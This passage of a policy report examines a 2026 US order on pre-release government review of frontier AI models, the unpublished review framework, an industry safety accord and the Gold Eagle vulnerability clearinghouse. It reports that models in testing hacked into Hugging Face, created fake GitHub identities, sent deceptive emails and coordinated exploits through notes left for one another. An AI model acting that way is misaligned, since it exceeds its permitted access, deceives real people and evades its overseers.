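It is unclear how much say officials had over the list. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*. OpenAI's milder public announcement said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to Roytburg and Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company said it sent names and the government gave feedback. Feedback can amount to a veto if the company always follows it. None of these accounts mentions officials turning down a customer,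 which would have answered the question.

CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

Altman said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*. A developer that has to alter its product before officials are satisfied is dealing with something closer to a regulator than one that only loses a few weeks of sales while it waits. Altman was happy for the government to test models as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round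 to go more smoothly.

The sequence closely resembled the one in section 3, and the main difference was who ran it. Commerce's testers evaluated the model, and Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the preview because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to an Axios source. Under section 3, the NSA director decides which models qualify, and there is no approval step.

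### Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google's release caused the least friction. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model trained to find and patch software flaws. Popa and Flynn (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that in two hours of work on Google's own systems, the model found flaws that would let an attacker run code on them remotely and wrote a fully reliable exploit that bypassed standard protections. Google planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, through a limited pilot.

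Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google also said it had made the model available to the US government before its release. Popa and Flynn do not mention this in their post. They describe the restricted release as Google's own decision, made because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic had given a similar reason in April for holding back its first Mythos model.

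Of the three cases, this one looks most like the voluntary cooperation the order describes. It was also the easiest, because Google was not trying to sell Flash Cyber to the public and so gave up little by sharing it with officials. Its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would have been a harder case, but it was still in testing that day, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Pro was reportedly months behind schedule, though Axios did not link the delay to the government.

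### The argument that a licensing system already exists

Some observers concluded straight after 12 June that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model, as the newsletter Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the US had had an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules, since Mythos appeared.

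*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published later in the summer by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument. The centre accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because the administration now sets the standards that models must meet, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. In its view, the export controls had the most effect, because they were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, and the centre is certain that OpenAI had taken note.

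Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* drew the same connection, saying companies needed to keep the government happy while Fable's fate was "fresh in everyone's minds".

The centre worries more about abuse. It argues that, without public rules, a president could secretly allow one political party's committee to use a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other, or delay a company's release to help a competitor. It does not allege that either has happened. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

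In a statement on 12 June, written as it was switching off its own models, Anthropic supported a similar government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process. The company and the administration therefore agreed that officials should sometimes be able to stop a model, but they disagreed about who should set the rules and whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify stopping one.

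On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They complained that the arrangement was opaque, improvised and unpredictable, even if the security concerns were real. They did not call it a licensing system, but they too wanted a statute.

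The senators asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards the administration applied, whether it would use export controls again to keep foreigners in the United States from using models, and how a company could rebut a finding or appeal. In the seventh question, they asked what legal authority officials relied on when they told a company, even informally, to modify a model, including when they raised the possibility of export controls if it did not.

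They also argued that unpredictability helps China, since customers who can't count on American models may switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they wrote that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension, but they did not show that the suspension caused the rise. Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, made the argument more generally in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He wrote that strict controls on encryption, commercial satellites and night-vision equipment had pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives.

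### The White House's denial and the case for speed

An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the broad launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the order's disclaimer about licensing and said all testing and meetings were voluntary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

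This was correct about OpenAI's legal position. No one has identified a rule that OpenAI would have broken by launching on 26 June. But on that date Anthropic still needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable.

According to Smillie, OpenAI also used the disputed phrase, saying it had received a "green light" from US government leadership. OpenAI and the White House could be describing the same conversations. If officials told OpenAI they had no remaining concerns, the company could have taken that as clearance, while the White House considered it only an opinion.

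The security case for acting quickly does not depend on whether the process was voluntary. Sacks said the Amazon jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An export lawyer at Centre Law Group argued in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed this, a fast and sweeping suspension was the cautious choice. They could stop foreigners from using the model first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Waiting can cause harm that later correction can't undo, since an attacker who has already found a flaw will still know about it.

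Events in July made such fears harder to dismiss. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models.

But the argument for speed is only as strong as the evidence behind it, which officials gave Anthropic only verbally. If the company's tests are right, the suspension denied foreigners help they could still get from several other models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked in *The Fable Fiasco* whether the government would now have a kill switch every time someone reported a vulnerability. The controls also came after the government had helped test Fable's safeguards, so cooperating before the launch had not protected Anthropic. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the order offers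 no safe harbour, which would promise participating companies protection from later action.

### Telling persuasion from compulsion

The testing alone is little evidence that the review was compulsory, because CAISI was already testing unreleased models before the order, under agreements that developers had signed without any threat of export controls. In June, officials also began to influence when a model came out and who could use it.

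The most useful evidence would be how the government treats a company that refuses a request. Anthropic may be one example. If Sacks's account is right, it refused a request and received a binding order, which any other developer would reasonably read as a warning. But its case was unusual because its model was already on sale, someone had reported a specific jailbreak, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. If a developer declined a request to delay an unreleased model without suffering any consequences, that would be strong evidence that companies were free to refuse.

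Written messages between officials and OpenAI would also help show whether the review was voluntary. If anyone mentioned export controls while asking for the limited preview, the request was a threat. Otherwise, OpenAI might still have feared export controls, but it had other reasons to agree. On 8 June it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a quarrel with the government could have hurt the sale. OpenAI described the preview as the surest route to a broad launch within weeks, which is consistent with both fear of export controls and these other reasons.

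On the public evidence, "licensing system" overstates what existed by the end of July. A licensing system applies a known requirement to everyone, whereas here one company faced a legal requirement for 18 days and another agreed to a request. But the critics are right that the government had leverage, because after 12 June a developer with a model as capable as Mythos could not safely assume it was free to refuse.

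Much of the detail comes from unnamed sources, including which White House offices approached OpenAI, Lutnick's wish to see the model approved, and the claim that officials asked Anthropic to pause before they imposed controls, although Sacks has publicly said something similar. The White House's denial that it gives permission also came from an official whom Axios did not name. The strongest evidence is Lutnick's letters, the companies' announcements and Altman's interview, but none of these includes what officials told OpenAI would happen if it refused.

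## What is in the unpublished review framework, and how has it been used?

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", which had passed two days earlier. The next day White House staff went through it with a group of AI companies. The White House did not publish it, and most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings who spoke to reporters anonymously.

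The administration has said very little on the record about the framework. The official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said officials were discussing next steps with industry and dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

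That remark implies that the framework is not classified. The order makes the cyber benchmark secret, but it doesn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it, so the administration is keeping it private by choice. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

### What people briefed on the meetings described

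The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. The table compares their account with the order's text and officials' public statements.

| Subject | The order and official statements | Unnamed sources | Still undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or a national security risk |
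| Open models | No mention in the review provisions | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them once released | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Handling of the model | "Appropriate" requirements on security, confidentiality and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees; what happens to the model afterwards |
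| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices | Which offices; who settles disagreements |
| Timing | Up to 30 days' access; developers may ask about models still in development | Officials want models as close to public release as possible | When the 30 days start; what happens if officials want longer |
| Trusted partners | The government and developers select them together | No criteria reported | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

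The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's. The order's definition is based on hacking ability, whereas "national security risks" could also include helping someone make a biological weapon. The two definitions would be consistent if officials used the classified cyber threshold to decide which models were national security risks. But the sources said the framework had no clear definition, so a developer whose model was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking could not be sure whether the model was covered.

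What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. A model that leads the field in August may be behind several others by December, and could then fall outside the definition while being just as dangerous. People familiar with the talks expected many companies with less advanced systems to be excluded.

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean that a developer's own staff might be unable to use their model freely while the government examined it. That would be a significant restriction, because AI companies use unreleased models for their own work. Many proposals for regulating AI have paid little attention to this internal use. But the limits more likely apply to government employees.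 The order's insider-risk requirements concern the government's access, and Axios described the limits alongside secure storage and access logs, which help prevent a model from leaking while someone other than its developer holds it.

Another reason for tight controls is that testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute found that during its cybersecurity evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A locked building and an access log would not have prevented this, so the framework's "high-security environments" would also need to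 control what a model can reach over the internet.

Reviewing a model when it is nearly finished, as officials prefer, reduces the risk that findings will go out of date, but it gives the developer little time to fix serious problems and misses what the model does inside the company before then. OpenAI's researchers traced the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for each other in an internal code repository. They later used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A government review in the last month before launch would have come too late to catch this.

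### Why leaving out open models matters

Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can add a new filter after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, or switch the model off. When a developer publishes the weights of an open model, anyone can download the model, change it and run it, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

For security, early warning would help most with open models, because nobody can take back a copy once attackers have it. If an open model could break into hospital networks, a month's notice would let hospitals patch their systems before attackers got the model. Excluding open models leaves the government with no agreed way to get that notice, though developers could still offer it.

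Nolan reports that some observers thought the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would have fewer hurdles to clear. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use, sent staff to the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models and had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Axios reported that the meetings covered open models, but not that Huang had asked for the exclusion.

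The exclusion mainly affects American and allied developers. Critics pointed out that it leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary review would probably never have reached those models, because a Chinese company would have little reason to give an American intelligence agency an unreleased model.

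Companies that work with open models told Nolan's sources or other reporters they did not know whether they could submit a model, or what would follow if they did. Some argued that being left out could be worse than being included, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. A bank choosing between two models may well treat a completed review as a mark of quality, even though the order sets no standard that models must meet.

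### The case for secrecy

The White House did not explain its decision to withhold the framework when Semafor asked (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). The case for secrecy therefore has to be drawn from the order and what critics concede.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the benchmark would give attackers practice material, since a good test of hacking ability contains realistic attack problems and ways of checking whether a solution works. De Mooy (2026), who criticizes the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, agrees that some technical detail should stay classified.

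But this argument does not extend to the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review lasts, how a developer can appeal or what makes a company eligible to be a trusted partner would not make it easier to attack a power station. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its own assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability and keep the detailed tests secret.

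An unpublished framework is also easier to revise as models improve, which is an advantage when the strongest model changes every few months. But keeping it unpublished also lets officials treat two companies differently without outsiders being able to tell.

### The case for publication

Secrecy hampers the review, which is voluntary and works only if developers choose to join. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings might not join because they knew too little about the scheme. A company would have to decide, without having read the terms, whether to give the government its most valuable product.

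The companies that attended included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, three of which had already commented on the draft. Attendees have an advantage because they can plan their launches around the review, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Stan (2026) makes this the main objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The direct harm may be modest for now, since most small companies have no model that would be covered, but it would become more serious for a company whose next model might be.

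Allied governments also lack information about the framework. Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as a trusted partner; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain has a particular interest because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release, and one of Conner's questions in October was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

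On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Free Press Action on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They also argued that a document known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. They wanted Congress to see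 the framework before writing laws on the same subject.

The coalition's breadth suggests that people object to the secrecy whether they want more regulation or less. The signers include the Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, and R Street, whose Adam Thierer had told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

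The organisers' announcement of the letter, Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, overstated the framework's role by calling it the only federal check on AI models before deployment. CAISI still runs its own voluntary testing programme, which the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in May as evidence that the administration could get what it wanted without coercion. CAISI's work has also become harder to follow. Days after Trump signed the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

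### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

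Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies process the group's requests faster. Even if the motion succeeds, the agencies could still withhold records under the law's exemptions, which cover properly classified information, confidential business information and some internal deliberations. The White House official's remark in August makes it harder for the government to withhold the framework itself as classified. The NSA is not a defendant, so the suit is unlikely to produce any records the agency holds about the benchmark.

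Democrats in Congress have also kept asking questions. Five senators wrote in early August about the improvised handling of that summer's releases. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question is reasonable because three of the companies the framework applies to had seen a draft, though the order did tell agencies to design it with developers.

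De Mooy set out what a published version should contain, none of which requires disclosing any test questions. She wants a fixed maximum review period, after which a model could be released unless officials name the law that lets them block it. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

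### Has any developer used it?

Officials told companies at the August briefing that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than ten weeks after the deadline, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

It is also unclear whether companies have formally committed to anything. Nolan reported that those at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but neither she nor Axios described a signed agreement. Agreeing to a plan at a staff-level meeting does not bind a company to submit its next model. Their August accounts named no model that had gone through the review.

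OpenAI released its Astra model between the August briefing and the coalition's letter. Gold cited the release as one reason pressure to publish the framework had grown, but did not report whether the government had reviewed Astra under it.

For later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, the obvious place to look for evidence is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and the tests it went through. A mention of government testing there would not be enough to show that the developer had used the framework, because CAISI could have done the testing. Better evidence would be a statement that the NSA had found the model to be covered, or that the government had received it a set number of days before the developer's other partners. Developers may not be free to publish the NSA's finding, because the threshold for coverage is classified.

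This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the scheme. The review may have given the government months of useful warning if every leading developer has submitted its models. If none has, the framework may have had little practical effect, and the government may still be relying on CAISI and private conversations. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without yearly figures like those De Mooy proposed.

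### The White House accord of 29 September

In late September the administration made a second arrangement with the industry, and this time published the text. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

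Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for their companies. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which had taken part in the August briefing, did not sign.

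The accord calls for four layers of controls at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
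2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

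Under the framework, government officials examine a nearly finished model shortly before release, while the accord has companies monitor their own models throughout training and use, with help from auditors they choose. The accord explicitly covers biological and chemical risks. It also addresses models that break into other systems during testing. Such break-ins had happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a review just before launch would miss them.

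In exchange for this wider scope, the government has no part in the checking. Mascellino's summary mentions no duty to publish an auditor's findings or send them to officials. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. But his own order depends on government testers being able to learn something useful about a model in 30 days.

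Self-policing can fail even when a company's own staff see the danger. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal safety team of the kind the accord describes would not have helped much unless the board had also heard the warnings and overruled the executives. That is the board committee's intended role, and the accord's value probably depends more on these committees than on any other layer.

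The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, again described as a Trump adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Bills that would require testing

The accord says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Several bills in Congress would go further than either voluntary arrangement.

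The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 comes closest to a testing mandate. As De Mooy describes it, the bill would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It would identify those systems by a training threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a tenth of that.

Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross a computing threshold, which they can't do with the order's classified test. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. De Mooy points out that developers can plan a training run to stay just below the threshold, that better methods get more ability out of the same computation, and that cheap further training can make a model much more capable afterwards. She would use the threshold only to select which models to test for what they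 can do.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, told reporters that this work "belongs in a civilian agency" where people can see and question it, in contrast to a review in which the NSA makes the main decision. The Center for American Progress regards this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address both the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. A narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious AI incident. It would not require anyone to test a model before release.

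The five senators who wrote in August asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework", according to MeriTalk. But at the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, Duball reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus on new ones had been "elusive".

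## What does the order do about AI-enabled hacking?

Sections 2 and 4 of the order concern the computers that hackers might attack with AI. Section 2 gives agencies six tasks, and section 4 instructs prosecutors. Both sections would matter even if every developer declined the pre-release review, which only section 3 covers, because attackers can also use models that never went through it.

| Task | Responsible office | Due | Published result |
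| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | None required |
| Defend Pentagon systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | None required |
| Issue directives and guidance for civilian agencies; help small operators get defensive tools | CISA | 2 July | Directive 26-04, 10 June |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | "Gold Eagle", announced 14 July |
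| Look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 2 July | None required |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | None required |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-enabled hacking | Attorney General | No deadline | None required |

Some of these tasks would be hard to fail. The order told the Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for intelligence and military networks, to take "appropriate and expeditious action". OMB only had to determine whether any grant programme had suitable money available, so it could comply by concluding that none did. Treasury and CISA, by contrast, had to produce something that outsiders could see.

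### Why uncoordinated scanning causes trouble

Finding a serious software flaw used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Models such as Claude Mythos greatly reduced that work, so the bottleneck is now checking reports and writing fixes.

Suppose 30 companies use the same free software library and each scans it with the same AI model. They will find many of the same flaws. The library's maintainer, who may be a volunteer, then gets 30 differently worded reports of one flaw, along with some reports of flaws that don't exist, and has to read them all to tell them apart. Another library with a worse flaw may get no attention. And because 30 companies now know about an unpatched flaw, it is more likely to leak.

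Delay in patching has also become more dangerous. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. It cited a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks.

Even when a patch exists, someone has to find every product that needs it. Many commercial products contain open-source code that their makers never documented. After hackers attacked Log4j, a free logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

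A central body could merge the 30 reports into one, confirm the flaw is real, send it to the maintainer once and then tell everyone who uses the library. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse like this would "convert AI noise into defensive signal" if its managers ran it well.

### How the clearinghouse is meant to work

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. Treasury houses the project, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

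Officials described the process to reporters, including those at The Record, in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Together with later statements from CISA and its contractor, their account gives four steps:

1. Participants coordinate their scans so that they don't waste effort searching the same code. Officials said they would use closed models for the search, including Mythos, which the Commerce Department had restricted only a month earlier.
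2. Reports arrive through an online platform called VINCE, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools analyse the reports and remove duplicates. The institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, can then contact the software's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public.
3. Engineers from government and industry rank the confirmed flaws by urgency.
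4. The engineers help to fix the flaws, and the clearinghouse sends patches and warnings to software companies, agencies and infrastructure operators. At the launch, its administrators were still building a way to share this information without leaking it.

The specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive expected the least from the first two steps. Moussouris pointed out that coordinating scans works only for those who take part, and researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like. She thought stopping federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans would be a more realistic gain. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, said the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

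The last two steps won more support, because the government has information that software companies lack. It may know which industries a criminal gang is attacking, or what a foreign intelligence service wants to sabotage, and can use that to tell a maintainer which of 50 flaws to fix first. It can also publicise patches that users have written for versions of a program that its maker no longer supports.

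### Too many places to report a flaw

The White House and CISA describe the relationship between Gold Eagle and VINCE somewhat differently. The White House presented VINCE as the entry point to Gold Eagle. In its August guidance, CISA treats Gold Eagle as an additional channel for large volumes of AI-generated reports and tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional" ones, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

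CISA then scheduled a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must submit it there, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. VINCE-NT is probably the system that reporters at the July briefing wrote down as "VINTS".

Industry has also built its own channels: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Lorenc hoped they would all cooperate, and predicted "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Needing a flowchart would be awkward for a project meant to reduce duplication, but if everyone followed it, it would still be better than sending a volunteer 30 separate emails.

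Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in, since "the private sector is doing a great job here." Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have a stake in how much of this work the government takes on. But Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had built something new instead of putting more resources into existing channels.

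Several of these specialists objected to Treasury's leadership. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gives Treasury some claim to the role. But Moussouris said that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and that Treasury had neither. Stamos noted that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He wanted the administration to restaff the agency, which he said Trump had hollowed out.

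### Who will do the repairs?

Moussouris doubted that CERT/CC could afford enough analysts, and without them reports could wait weeks or months for human review. A growing backlog of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of attacking a thousand separate projects.

The shortage is worse among the people who install the fixes. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said every team he had worked with had more repairs than it could complete even before AI added more. He argued that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that repairs require.

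One of the order's smaller tasks is a grant review to find money for applicants who are developing AI to detect flaws. This would add to the number of reports without paying anyone to deal with them. Another addresses the problem more directly by telling the Office of Personnel Management to expand the cybersecurity track of the United States Tech Force, a programme that recruits technologists into government. But the order doesn't say how many people to recruit or which agencies should get them.

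### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a record that it knew about the problem. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) includes a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Treasury's role may increase this risk, since the department includes the office that supervises national banks.

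The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA. It shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats, and it lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Wiley's lawyers advised companies to check whether those protections cover everything they would do through Gold Eagle, and suggested that contracts with the clearinghouse might fill any gaps.

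The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In July, a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record. The president created the clearinghouse by order, but only Congress can supply the legal protection it relies on.

Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, thought companies would hesitate most to report flaws that had no fix yet. He told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, that he wanted the law amended to protect companies that report voluntarily. Early reporting would help most with unfixed flaws, so weak protection could leave Gold Eagle with a large collection of flaws that have already been fixed.

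### The directive to federal agencies

CISA can order civilian agencies to secure their systems by issuing a binding operational directive. On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and let the less dangerous ones wait. They rank each flaw by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
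- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that hackers are known to have exploited
- whether an attacker could automate the attack
- how much damage or control a successful attack would give

The directive cut the time allowed for urgent repairs to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. In some cases an agency must also check whether anyone broke in before it applied the patch, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

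CISA's notice mentions AI, which may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, but it doesn't mention the order. The directive also combines and updates two older ones, which is a lot of work for eight days, so CISA had probably been preparing it already. Wiley's lawyers describe it as following the order, and it does what the first part of CISA's task required. But the directive is weak evidence that the order changed what the agency did.

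It also affects companies that sell cloud services to government agencies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services, responded by making its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

Agencies may struggle to meet the three-day deadline. CISA's list of exploited flaws already has more than 1,600 entries with mandatory deadlines, and agencies have been missing those deadlines, according to the specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Letting agencies postpone minor repairs should help by freeing staff for urgent ones.

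### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

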